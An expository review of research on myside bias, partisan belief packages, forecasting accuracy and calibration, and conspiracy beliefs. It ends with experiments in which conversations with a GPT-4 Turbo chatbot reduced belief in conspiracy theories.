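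Some participants favored looking for drawbacks more than others did, and the difference was about the same in important and trivial situations. Support for open-minded standards therefore seems fairly general. The usual open-mindedness questionnaire predicted answers less consistently. In the first study it predicted them poorly for situations in which few people saw a need to look for drawbacks, but in the second study that pattern almost reversed. Participants were asked how people ought to think, not how they themselves thought, and choosing a flatmate or a gift does not involve political convictions. The results are compatible with Baron's explanation but do not test the part about politics.

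### Whether favouring one's own beliefs is a mistake

In *Is Myside Bias Irrational?*, a review of Stanovich's book, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that much of what researchers count as bias is sensible reasoning about sources. A surprising report may mean either that one's belief is wrong or that the reporter is unreliable. A person who is already confident in the belief has good reason to suspect the reporter.

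Suppose Ann is 90% sure that raising the minimum wage costs jobs, and Bob is 90% sure that it does not. Both read two newspapers, Red and Blue. Ann and Bob each think there is a 50% chance that a given paper is honest and prints only the truth, and a 50% chance that it always prints its party's line. Red reports that the wage rise costs jobs, and Blue reports that it does not, so at most one paper is honest. Ann and Bob keep their opinions because the reports cancel out, but Ann now thinks there is a 45% chance that Red is honest and a 5% chance that Blue is, while Bob's figures are reversed.

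The papers then disagree about whether a gun law saves lives, which Ann and Bob both initially thought was 50% likely. Blue reports that it does, and Red reports that it does not. If the law does not save lives, Ann expects to see these reports unless Blue is honest, so she gives them a 95% chance. If it does, she expects to see them unless Red is honest, so she gives them a 55% chance.

| | Ann | Bob |
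|---|---|---|
| Chance that the wage rise costs jobs, before and after the first reports | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that Red is honest, after the first reports | 45% | 5% |
| Chance that Blue is honest, after the first reports | 5% | 45% |
| Chance that the gun law saves lives, before the second reports | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the gun law saves lives, after the second reports | 37% | 63% |

Ann and Bob read the same papers and followed the same rules of probability, but they now disagree about guns because they disagreed about wages. Levy points out that this process can go further, because people who have learned to expect false reports from a source will hardly react to its next report.

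Stanovich accepts most of this. He thinks it is rational for people, including scientists, to judge new evidence by earlier beliefs that came from evidence, which he calls "knowledge projection." The mistake is to judge new evidence by a belief one merely wishes were true. He imagines a psychology professor who knows the evidence that intelligence is partly heritable but would prefer that it were not. The professor can reasonably doubt a new study because it conflicts with the existing evidence, but doubting it because it conflicts with that preference would be irrational myside bias.

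Stanovich recommends starting from a probability of 50% for convictions. If Ann and Bob had done this on wages, they would have trusted the two papers equally and would still agree about guns. Whether they should have started from 50% depends on where their 90% came from. Stanovich thinks most convictions come from temperament and from parents, friends and schools, and that people wrongly believe they reached them by reasoning.

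Levy replies that all reasoning starts from something the reasoner did not work out, and that learning from others without much thought can be as accurate as careful reflection. If he adds up a column of numbers and gets 945, but 28 schoolchildren each get 944, he should doubt his answer, even if he is better at arithmetic than any of them. Similarly, he argues, a voter who adopts party leaders' view on an unfamiliar subject gains evidence, because the leaders share the voter's values and are in closer touch with experts. Levy grants that his party is surely wrong on some issues, but he cannot tell which, so on any single issue he expects to do better by following it than by staying neutral.

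The comparison with the children has a weakness that Levy partly acknowledges when he asks whether opinions are independent. The children's twenty-eight answers are strong evidence because each child did the sum, but voters who repeat one senator's opinion add little to the senator's own judgement. Stanovich also objects that parties combine positions to win votes, not because the positions are true, and he advises people to judge each issue separately.

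In their exchange in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*, each accused the other of misreading him, and Levy conceded that perhaps neither had been clear enough. In 2023 Stanovich and Toplak wrote that it is unclear whether most myside thinking should count as an error at all. Levy went further in his book *Bad Beliefs*, arguing that people who hold false beliefs about matters such as climate change and vaccines are rational and respond appropriately to the evidence they have. If he is right, a person's false belief about vaccines is better evidence of whom they trust than of how well they reason. It would still help to predict their other mistakes, but mainly on subjects where they rely on the same people.

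### Politics and the rejection of science

In 2018 Bastiaan Rutjens, Robbie Sutton and Romy van der Lee compared doubts about climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, and found that each had different predictors. Political conservatism best predicted doubts about climate change, while religiosity and a concern for moral purity best predicted doubts about vaccines. Neither politics nor religion predicted doubts about genetically modified food. People who understood science better were more accepting of vaccines and modified food, but not of climate science.

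Political loyalty can also determine which conspiracy theory a suspicious person accepts. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* (de Gourville, Douglas and Sutton, 2025) compares two opposite kinds of theory. Denialist theories hold that climate change is a hoax or an exaggeration, for example that scientists overstate the threat to win funding. Warmist theories hold that powerful interests are hiding how serious climate change is, for example that the oil industry spreads the hoax claim to protect its profits. The table shows the correlations in four studies. Most of the "other theories" were unrelated to the climate, such as the theory that the moon landings were faked.

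| Participants | Denialist and warmist theories | Denialist and other theories | Warmist and other theories | Denialist theories and conservatism | Warmist theories and conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 228 Americans | −.12 | .42 | .36 | .55 | −.31 |
| 300 Americans | −.03 | .50 | .40 | .60 | −.25 |
| 299 British students | .24 | .56 | .34 | .26 | −.13 |
| 403 Americans | −.05 | .58 | .21 | .48 | −.28 |

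People who believed other conspiracy theories were more inclined to believe both kinds of climate theory. Yet in the three American samples, belief in one kind was almost unrelated to belief in the other, because conservatives were more inclined to believe one and less inclined to believe the other. If general conspiracy belief and conservatism were the only links between the two kinds, and were unrelated to each other, general conspiracy belief would contribute .42 × .36, or .15, to the correlation in the first study, and conservatism would contribute .55 × −.31, or −.17, so the two would nearly cancel out.

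Politics mattered much less among the British students, whose average age was under 20. For them the two contributions are .19 and −.03, which imply a correlation of .16, compared with an observed correlation of .24. The researchers suggest that younger and less politically experienced people may accept theories from both sides. The researchers also worded the two kinds of theory more similarly in this study, which could have raised the correlation.

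Denialist theories contradict the evidence that human activity is warming the climate, whereas warmist theories fit that evidence and often cite documented links between fossil fuel companies and climate disinformation. So a conservative is more likely than an equally suspicious liberal to be wrong about the climate, even if they reason equally well. In the American studies, denial that humans are changing the climate correlated with conservatism at .46 to .63 but with belief in other conspiracy theories at only .25 to .30. At the weaker correlation, someone above the median in climate denial has a 58% to 60% chance of also being above the median in belief in other conspiracy theories.

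### Why unrelated opinions come in packages

Many Americans favour legal abortion, strict gun control, a higher minimum wage, more immigration, affirmative action, universal health care and strong action on climate change. Many others oppose all seven. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers, and these two are the most common. But an opinion about when abortion is acceptable seems to have no bearing on how a minimum wage affects employment.

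In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden considers several principles that might connect each side's political views and finds that none fully works. A preference for small government does not explain why conservatives want the state to ban abortion. Religion might explain views on abortion and marriage but hardly explains views on immigration or the climate. Sympathy for the weak does not distinguish the sides either, since opponents of abortion say they are defending the weakest of all.

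Joshi (2020) and Huemer (2016), two philosophers whom Hedden quotes, think these packages should worry the people who hold them. If conservatives are right on all seven questions, liberals are wrong on all seven. Someone answering by coin toss would get all seven wrong only once in 128 attempts, so ignorance alone cannot explain why millions of people would do so. Joshi argues that a partisan who trusts the whole package must believe that their own side is reliable on a wide range of unrelated questions and that the other side is reliably wrong on them. He finds no plausible psychological explanation for why the other side would be reliably wrong. Huemer similarly argues that stupid or ignorant people should have beliefs unrelated to the truth, not systematically opposed to it.

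Hedden answers that a side can be wrong on every disputed question without being unreliable in general. Liberals and conservatives agree that slavery should be illegal, that people of different races may marry, and that the government may require drivers to wear seat belts. People no longer regard these as political questions because both sides give the same answer. The disputed questions are a small subset of all questions, and on each of them one side must be wrong.

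He then uses a simple model to show that being part of a cluster can be a good sign. Some people think independently, and each has a better than even chance of being right on each question, say 60%. The rest copy all their answers from an opinion leader, who is no more reliable than anyone else. With ten questions, an independent thinker has a .6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten right, which is higher than the chance of giving any other particular set of answers. Among 100,000 independent thinkers, about 605 would give the ten correct answers, while only about 119 would give any particular set with four mistakes. The independent thinkers therefore form a cluster around the truth, and any other clusters come from copying.

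Hedden concludes that someone at the centre of one of two clusters has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, compared with 0.6% for a person chosen at random. The 50% figure assumes that a person is equally likely to be in either cluster, which is false if one is much larger. Suppose that another 100,000 people copy a leader who is wrong on some questions. The clusters then contain about 605 and 100,000 people, and a person chosen at random from the two combined has only a 0.6% chance of being right about everything, up from 0.3% before we learned that they belonged to a cluster. Hedden is right that belonging to a cluster is a good sign in his model, but it can be a very weak one.

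The model also gives partisans less reason for confidence on single issues. Where two clusters disagree and nothing else distinguishes them, Hedden says a member's confidence should fall from 60% to about 50%. If members realise that they copied their answers, they should become nearly certain that the other cluster is right. Hedden accepts that the model is probably unrealistic in many ways and that the cluster around the truth need not be large or well known. He also notes that the model leaves out people's ability to examine the evidence on each issue.

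Large parties look more like groups whose members copy their beliefs than groups whose members agree because their beliefs are true, and the example of Ann and Bob's newspapers shows how people could come to copy without being unreasonable. A partisan's false belief that belongs to their party's package therefore mostly shows which party they trust. It helps predict their views on guns or immigration but does little to predict whether they believe in ghosts. A false belief that their own party rejects is better evidence of how they think, because they are more likely to have arrived at it themselves.

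## Forecasting, confidence and knowing what one knows

Researchers who study partisan reasoning have to decide which beliefs the evidence supports, and partisans dispute those decisions. Forecasts are easier to judge because the outcome shows how accurate they were. If a conservative and a liberal both predict next year's unemployment rate, no researcher has to decide whose view of the economy is irrational. Neither can look up the answer in advance, although they can copy other people's forecasts.

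### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The forecaster gives a probability for each possible outcome. The score is the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and what happened, where 1 stands for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. If someone says that an event is 75% likely and it happens, the score is:

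(1 − .75)² + (0 − .25)² = .125

If the event does not happen, the score is 1.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

Forecasters score best on average by reporting what they believe. A person who correctly believes that an event is 75% likely can expect to score .75 × .125 + .25 × 1.125, or .375. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 50% worsens the expected score to .5.

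A forecaster's score improves with knowledge as well as calibration. A forecaster who always says 30% in a town where it rains on 30% of days scores .42 on average. Suppose a second forecaster there says 90% on 20 days out of 100, and it rains on 18 of them. She says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score of .24 because she can partly tell wet days from dry ones. Researchers call that ability discrimination. Alexander did not see how to separate calibration from knowledge when two people disagree about a single event, but a long record of forecasts makes it possible.

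### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between university teams. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt, and who would win Taiwan's presidential election.

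*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the forecasts of 743 people on 199 questions over the first two years. The average Brier score was .30, compared with .53 for someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could have looked skilled by choosing easy ones, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

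Forecasters who did well early tended to do well later. After the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had attempted about 15 of them on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. Over the rest of the two years, the two groups' accuracy differed by more than half a standard deviation on average. If accuracy had been mostly luck, the gap would have disappeared.

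Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites two figures from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year, and the correlation between one year's performance and the next was .65 across all forecasters. Someone above the median in one year therefore had about a 73% chance of being above it the next.

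The 70% figure is higher than a correlation of .65 would produce. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 27% of the top 2% should still be in the top 2% a year later. Much of the difference may be because the project put superforecasters together in elite teams, where they shared more information and became more accurate. In the project's experiments, forecasters randomly assigned to ordinary teams also did better than those who worked alone. The 70% is therefore good evidence of skill, but the superforecasters gained some of that skill by working with good teammates.

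Other measures of consistency are lower. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report correlations of .37 and .44 between forecasters' rankings at the end of one season and the next. When researchers instead divided the questions at random into two halves, people's scores on the halves correlated at .75. Accuracy thus seems steadier across questions than across years. Kokotajlo suggests one reason is that volunteers have children, change jobs or stop reading the news for a month.

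### Who forecasts well

The table shows how strongly various traits, conditions and habits correlated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Positive figures mean better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Completing visual patterns (a test of intelligence) | .23 |
| Cognitive reflection | .15 |
| Political knowledge, first and second year | .18 and .20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .10 |
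| Training in probability | .17 |
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Time spent thinking before a forecast | .30 |
| How often the person updated forecasts | .49 |

Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, but weakly. Someone above the median on the pattern test had a 57% chance of being above the median in accuracy, and for open-mindedness the chance was 53%. The figures would probably be higher in the general population, because the volunteers were unusually able and so differed little in ability. All of them had a degree, and they did about as well on the trick problems as students at MIT.

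Habits predicted accuracy better than traits did. People who often revised their forecasts tended to be much more accurate, perhaps because revising a forecast requires following the news. The correlation between pattern test scores and accuracy also fell during the tournament, from .22 on the first 50 questions to .10 on the last 50. This fits the suggestion Mellers and colleagues had made in advance that practice might make up for differences in ability.

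The researchers also tested whether the same people did well on different kinds of question. They sorted the questions by region, format and how long they stayed open, and calculated a separate score for each category. The scores correlated positively, and a single factor accounted for much of the variation. None of the superforecasters could have been an expert on every subject, so this is evidence of a skill that carries over between subjects as different as Latin American politics and the Chinese economy.

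However, the forecasting questions were nearly all geopolitical or economic. A person who reads the world news every morning and often updates their forecasts will do well on both Greek debt and North Korea, but these habits are little help in judging whether magnets cure pain. Kokotajlo thinks the best forecasters' methods look like general skills for finding the truth, since geopolitics is itself a varied subject, but he acknowledges that the questions were mainly about geopolitical events at most a few years ahead.

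Tetlock's earlier research on political experts tests carry-over more directly. Between 1987 and 2003 he collected experts' predictions on questions inside and outside their specialities. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, calibration inside an expert's speciality correlated at .39 with calibration outside it. For discrimination, the ability to tell likely from unlikely events, the correlation was .31, so an expert who was better than most colleagues in one area had about a 60% chance of being better than most in others. Even within politics, much of the skill seems to be specific to a subject, although chance errors in the scores also lower these correlations.

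### Superforecasters on laboratory tasks

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017, *How generalizable is good judgment?*) gave two surveys to superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates to find out whether good forecasters have good judgement more broadly. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186.

In both surveys, participants read statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of the Second Thomas Shoal", or the same statement with "almost impossible", "doubtful", "possible" or "almost certain" in place of "likely". They gave the probability they thought the phrase expressed, and the lowest and highest probabilities it could plausibly mean. The superforecasters generally gave narrower ranges. For "almost certain" in the first survey, their ranges averaged 20 percentage points, compared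 with 28 for regular forecasters and 33 for students. They also put "almost certain" and "almost impossible" further apart. But they were just as likely as the others to interpret a phrase differently depending on the event.

The first survey contained three puzzles about choosing evidence:

- Participants intercepted a coded message from one of two enemy teams and could steal two of four records to identify the sender. Each record showed how often one team used one feature of the message, such as a particular cipher. Two records help only if they describe the same feature for both teams.
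- A patient had an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another. Participants chose between a test that was likely to come back positive for the likelier disease and a more informative test for the other one.
- A patient had an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of having one of two others. A scan would help tell the two rarer diseases apart, but whatever the result, the first disease would remain the most likely and the treatment would be the same. Participants had to say whether to order the scan.

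The second survey contained five problems about updating a probability. In one, the first jar holds 10 chocolate-chip cookies and 30 plain ones, and the second holds 20 of each. Someone picks a jar at random and draws a plain cookie. The chance that it came from the first jar is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

| Correct answers | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing useful records | 41% | 36% | 32% |
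| Choosing the more informative test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Refusing the useless scan | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Ball drawn from one of two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Crack in an engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Breast cancer test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

The superforecasters came first on every task in the table, although the differences on the records puzzle could easily be due to chance. On the five probability problems, superforecasters who got the answer wrong were generally about as far off as people in the other groups. More superforecasters seemed to know the rule, but those who did not were no better at guessing.

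The researchers then measured how closely the skills were related. They called the width of the ranges "consistency", the distance between the extreme phrases "discrimination" (which means something different in forecasting), and performance on the puzzles and probability problems "coherence".

| Pair of skills | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | .08 | .15 |
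| Coherence and discrimination | .13 | .25 |
| Consistency and discrimination | .22 | .39 |

The six correlations average .20. But the two measures in the last row come from the same task, so how a person uses the probability scale could affect both. The four correlations between different tasks average only .15, which means that someone above the median in one skill has a 55% chance of being above the median in another.

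The paper concludes that good judgement may be more unified than researchers had thought, based mainly on a score that combines each person's results. This score correlated with being a superforecaster at .46 in the first survey and .60 in the second, or .73 and more than .80 after correcting for low reliability. The correction treats disagreement between the measures as chance error, so it is too large if they disagree because they measure separate skills.

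The groups also differed in ways other than forecasting skill. The superforecasters were older and better educated than the students, and they had worked in teams. The researchers had picked regular forecasters who had worked alone and whom the project had not trained in probability. The study is therefore good evidence that excellent forecasters are also better than most people at using probabilities. It is weaker evidence for a general ability to be right, because every task involved probabilities or choosing evidence about them, and none involved a belief the participants cared about.

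### A one-hour test of forecasting

Distinguishing a good forecaster from a lucky one takes around a hundred questions, which in the Good Judgment Project meant waiting nine months. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, first released in November 2024) presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events, equivalent to a correlation of .87. Someone above the median on the test would have an 83% chance of being above the median in accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters identified in earlier tournaments, and two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile.

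Much of this success comes from using people's performance on some forecasts to predict their performance on others. The test combines reasoning puzzles with real forecasting questions, so it cannot be fully scored until those questions resolve. According to results summarised in *Telling the Future*, a newsletter by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the whole test explained more than 60% of the variation and the puzzles alone about 40%. One puzzle tests whether people think 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is the larger number.

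*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two sets of data from the same project. In a pilot study, 170 people recruited on Facebook forecast 15 quantities. About eight months later, 1,194 people forecast 36. The topics included economics, politics and popular entertainment, and participants predicted the value of each quantity on a future date. They gave several values for each, such as one they thought the true figure had an even chance of exceeding and others they thought it was unlikely to exceed or fall below. Their score depended on the distance between these values and the true one.

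In the pilot, average scores on the full set of puzzles, which took about 103 minutes, correlated at .70 with forecasting accuracy. Scores on a selection that took 17 minutes correlated at .61. In the larger study, scores on the full set correlated at about .67 with accuracy, three times the correlation between intelligence and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

Part of this difference probably comes from the participants, since the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were nearly all good at puzzles. The questions matter too, because predicting the next value of a series of numbers resembles some of the puzzles more than predicting a coup does. Carelessness could also raise the correlation, since a person who clicks through the puzzles without reading them is likely to do the same with the forecasts.

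In their account of the project, Merkle and colleagues found that most of the puzzles gave more information about people of below-average skill. The newsletter's author also notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. This fits Alexander's worry that a general factor might mostly separate people who are wrong about nearly everything from the rest. But the puzzles also distinguish among people with average scores, so that separation does not explain the whole result.

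None of these projects reported asking forecasters about ghosts, miracle cures or conspiracy theories, and no published study seems to have compared people's forecasting records with their unfounded beliefs. The likely size of the link has to be estimated from skills that correlate with both. In the study by Scherer and colleagues, scores on trick problems correlated at up to −.26 with belief in false health posts. If scores on the longer set of puzzles predicted such beliefs equally well, and nothing else connected the beliefs with forecasting, the correlation between forecasting accuracy and belief in false posts would be about −.17. Someone above the median in belief in false posts would then have a 56% chance of being below the median in forecasting accuracy.

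The creationist poll analyst's record of past forecasts is much better evidence of forecasting skill than the analyst's creationism is. Even the lowest year-to-year correlation for the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, .37, is more than twice this estimate.

### Confidence in one's own answers

Someone who often makes mistakes can limit the harm by noticing which of their answers are doubtful. If this ability extends across subjects, an overconfident belief about one subject would be a reason to doubt the same person's beliefs about others.

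Suppose Dana and Eli each answer 20 questions and get 15 right. Dana says she is 75% sure of every answer. Eli is 90% sure of ten answers, nine of which are right, and 60% sure of the other ten, six of which are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so neither is overconfident. But four of Eli's five mistakes are among the answers he was less sure of, while Dana's confidence gives no indication of which of her answers are wrong. Psychologists call Eli's advantage metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones.

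Some evidence suggests that the ability to sense one's own errors carries over from one kind of task to another. In one study, this ability in general knowledge correlated with the same ability in memory at about .40. A person who is better than most at sensing errors in a quiz would therefore have about a 63% chance of being better than most at sensing errors of memory. Both tasks involve recalling something and judging how reliable the recollection is, so the correlation may be lower for skills that have less in common.

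Calibration also carries over to some extent among similar tasks. Tetlock's experts showed this across questions inside and outside their specialities, and their calibration on short-term questions correlated at .53 with that on long-term ones. The link between a quiz and a set of forecasts is much weaker. Atanasov and Himmelstein report two seasons of a later tournament in which people took a political knowledge test and rated their confidence in their answers. Those who overestimated their knowledge made slightly worse forecasts, with correlations of .15 and .14. Merkle and colleagues found that calibration on general-knowledge questions was so uninformative about people's skill that it could be dropped from the set of puzzles. Alexander's figures linking calibration to opinions were similarly small.

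Other people's respect is not a good sign of calibration either. Among Tetlock's experts, those in greater demand as advisers and media commentators tended to be more overconfident (r = .33). Most audiences never see an expert's complete record, and confident predictions make better television than hedged ones.

Conspiracy beliefs seem to go with overconfidence even on tasks unrelated to conspiracies. Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025), in *Overconfidently Conspiratorial*, report eight studies with 4,181 American adults. People who believed more conspiracy theories overestimated how well they had done on tests of numeracy and perception. The link remained when the researchers controlled for analytic thinking and narcissism, and it was strongest for the least popular theories. Believers also overestimated how many people agreed with them. The theories had majority support only 12% of the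 time, but believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time.

Because nobody has a political or personal stake in a perception test, these results suggest a general tendency to trust one's own impressions. However, acquiescence could produce part of the link if people who agree with every theory also give high estimates of their own scores. Believers are more overconfident on average, but the studies do not show that most overconfident people believe conspiracy theories.

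Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, studied how well people sense their own errors, rather than how overconfident they are. In two samples, of 381 and 417 people, participants judged which of two briefly shown patches contained more dots, then rated their confidence. People with more radical political views, on the left or the right, did about as well on the task as others, but their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right. They also lowered their confidence less when shown further evidence after a wrong answer.

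Because the task was about dots, participants had no party to defend and no trusted source to follow. This rules out some of the explanations that make political reasoning hard to interpret, and it avoids the disagreement between Levy and Stanovich about what counts as a reasonable prior belief. The result also helps explain how a mistaken belief could last, since a person who is slow to notice mistakes will be slow to correct them.

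A radical political view can be well founded, though. People who wanted to abolish slavery in 1750 held a radical view, and they were right. The experiment therefore links poor insight to extreme opinions but does not show that people with poor insight are more often wrong about facts. To test that, researchers would need to measure the same people's ability to sense errors, their forecasts and their beliefs in several domains.

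## Experiments that change one belief and measure the others

An experiment that changes one belief can help show why beliefs occur together, which surveys rarely do. Suppose a man believes that the British secret service killed Princess Diana and that NASA staged the moon landings, and a friend persuades him that Diana died in an accident. If the Diana theory was part of his reason for thinking that governments hide such things, as in Goertzel's monological belief system, he should now find the moon theory less convincing.

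If both beliefs came from an earlier distrust of governments, the friend's arguments would weaken belief in the moon theory only if they also reduced that distrust. So if undiscussed beliefs change, either the beliefs support one another or the argument affected something they share. If the undiscussed beliefs stay the same, a shared cause is still possible, just as a lozenge can soothe a sore throat without helping a cough caused by the same cold.

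### Conversations with a chatbot

Such experiments used to be hard to run because few interventions reduced conspiracy beliefs much. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier rebuttals had been too general. Two people may believe in the same plot for different reasons, and a committed believer often knows more of the details than the person trying to refute it. A chatbot can respond to each believer's own reasons.

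In the first of two experiments, American adults rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The list included a plot to kill President Kennedy and the claim that Coca-Cola deliberately worsened its recipe to increase demand for the original. Each person then described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, whether or not it was on the list, and gave their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and the person rated that sentence on the same scale. The researchers analysed the answers of 774 people who had described a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher.

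The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of these people to discuss their theory with the model, which was instructed to persuade them out of it. The other 40% talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards everyone rated their own theory and the 15 listed theories again.

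Belief in the discussed theory fell 16.8 points more among people who heard the rebuttal than among controls. Of those who heard it, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. Two months later, belief in the discussed theory had not recovered. A second experiment with 1,553 people produced a smaller difference of 12.3 points. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and judged 127 true and one misleading.

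### How much of the change carried over

To find out whether other beliefs had changed, the researchers averaged each person's ratings of the listed theories, leaving out any that matched the one the person had discussed.

| Belief | Change after the rebuttal | Change among controls | Difference | Share of the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theory discussed | about −18 | about −1 | −16.8 | 100% |
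| Other listed theories | −3.05 | +1.64 | −4.69 | 28% |
| Other listed theories the person already believed | −9.39 | −3.32 | −6.07 | 36% |

Belief in the undiscussed theories fell a little over a quarter as much as belief in the discussed one. The difference was small, at .21 standard deviations. After two months the average was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

In the last row, controls' belief in theories they had rated above 50 fell by 3.32 points, even though they heard no rebuttal. When researchers select a person's highest ratings, some of those ratings are high by chance and will be lower next time. Subtracting the controls' change removes this effect and leaves a drop of 6.07 points. This figure is more informative than the average over all the theories, because someone who rated a theory at 5 out of 100 had almost no room to lower the rating.

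These shares, 28% to 36%, suggest that roughly two-thirds or more of the rebuttal's effect was specific to the theory discussed. If the conversation had changed only a general suspicion on which all the theories depend equally, belief in the undiscussed theories would have fallen as far as belief in the discussed one, except where it had no room to fall. If the conversation had only taught facts about one theory, belief in the others would not have changed.

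The carry-over is still fairly large compared with the ordinary correlation between these beliefs. Participants' ratings of the 15 theories had a reliability of .90, which implies an average correlation of about .38 between any two. If all the ratings vary equally, someone who rates one theory 16.8 points higher than another person does will, on average, rate a second theory about 6.3 points higher. The conversation produced a difference of 4.7 points on the other theories, about three-quarters as much. This is hard to explain if the beliefs are correlated only because of a common cause that the conversation left unchanged.

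Some of the carry-over could come from similarities among the listed theories. The list included theories about alien spacecraft at Area 51 and at Roswell, and about official plots to kill Kennedy and Martin Luther King. A person who learned why the Roswell wreckage was not alien also had a reason to doubt the spacecraft at Area 51. The researchers removed fewer than one listed theory per person, on average, for matching the targeted belief, so related theories could easily have remained in the average.

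### Later attacks and new theories

A stronger test is whether rebutting one theory affects how people react to a later event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this after two shootings in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. In July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and in September 2025 another killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Within about a week of each attack, the researchers recruited people who suspected a plot, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. Half discussed their theory with a chatbot that argued against it. The rest either read a list of known facts or talked about something else.

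Little was known about the attackers, so the chatbot had fewer facts to use. Even so, in both experiments, belief in the theory fell about 7 points more among people who discussed it with the chatbot than among people who talked about something else.

Two months after the Trump shooting, the police found another gunman hiding on Trump's property. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this second incident. Those who had discussed the first shooting with the chatbot were less likely to say that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second (odds ratio .52), or that the truth would stay hidden from most people (odds ratio .48). An odds ratio of .5 means the odds were half as high, so if half the controls held such a belief, a third of the other group would.

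The researchers preregistered the Kirk follow-up but not the Trump experiment, meaning that they published their analysis plan in advance only for the follow-up. Less than three weeks after Kirk's death, a man attacked a church in Michigan with guns and fire. When 872 of the Kirk believers answered questions about this attack, those who had talked to the chatbot were no less suspicious than the others. The difference was 0.46 points on a 100-point scale (*p* = .75, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large three times in four).

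This null result is weaker evidence against carry-over than it seems. The conversation lowered belief in the person's own Kirk theory by 7.5 points. If 28% of that had carried over, as in the 2024 experiment, suspicion about the Michigan attack would have fallen by about 2.1 points. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 2.4, so the study could not distinguish carry-over of that size from none.

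The same people also rated five general statements, such as the claim that small secret groups manipulate world events. The chatbot group scored 3.33 points lower on these statements (*p* = .044). However, some participants didn't return for the follow-up. When the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the dropouts, the difference shrank to 2.34 points and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .16).

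The researchers also estimated that 12% of each person's immediate change of mind about Kirk carried over to their views on the Michigan attack, and 19% to their general conspiracy beliefs. Such estimates can be positive even if nothing carried over. A single rating contains some chance error, so two ratings of the Kirk theory measure a person's general suspicion better than one. The second rating would therefore help predict suspicion about Michigan even if the conversation had changed no other belief. Consistent with this, the percentages did not differ significantly between the chatbot group and the controls. Costello's team describes the evidence for carry-over as only suggestive, and the Trump result needs a preregistered replication.

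### Why the other beliefs moved

The carry-over in the 2024 experiment has several possible explanations. Participants may have seen that the theories support one another, learned to weigh evidence better, become more cautious about any claim of a plot, come to trust the chatbot, or guessed which answers the researchers wanted.

Their ratings of true conspiracy theories help distinguish better judgement from caution, because better judgement should increase doubt only about false theories, while caution should increase doubt about all of them. The survey included three true theories: the CIA's mind-control experiments, a Pentagon proposal to stage terrorist attacks as a pretext for invading Cuba, and the tobacco industry's concealment of the dangers of smoking.

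The gap between belief in the true theories and belief in the false ones grew by 1.46 points more in the chatbot group than among controls, which was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .056). If participants had come to doubt only the false theories, the gap should have grown by about 4.7 points, because belief in those theories fell by that much. Even the top of the plausible range for the gap's growth, 2.95 points, is well below that. If the two analyses are comparable, belief in the true theories fell by about 3 points. Much of the carry-over would then come from participants becoming less willing to accept any theory, true or false, and a smaller part from their getting better at telling the two apart. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants may have distinguished less between true and false theories because the survey mixed a few true ones with many false ones.

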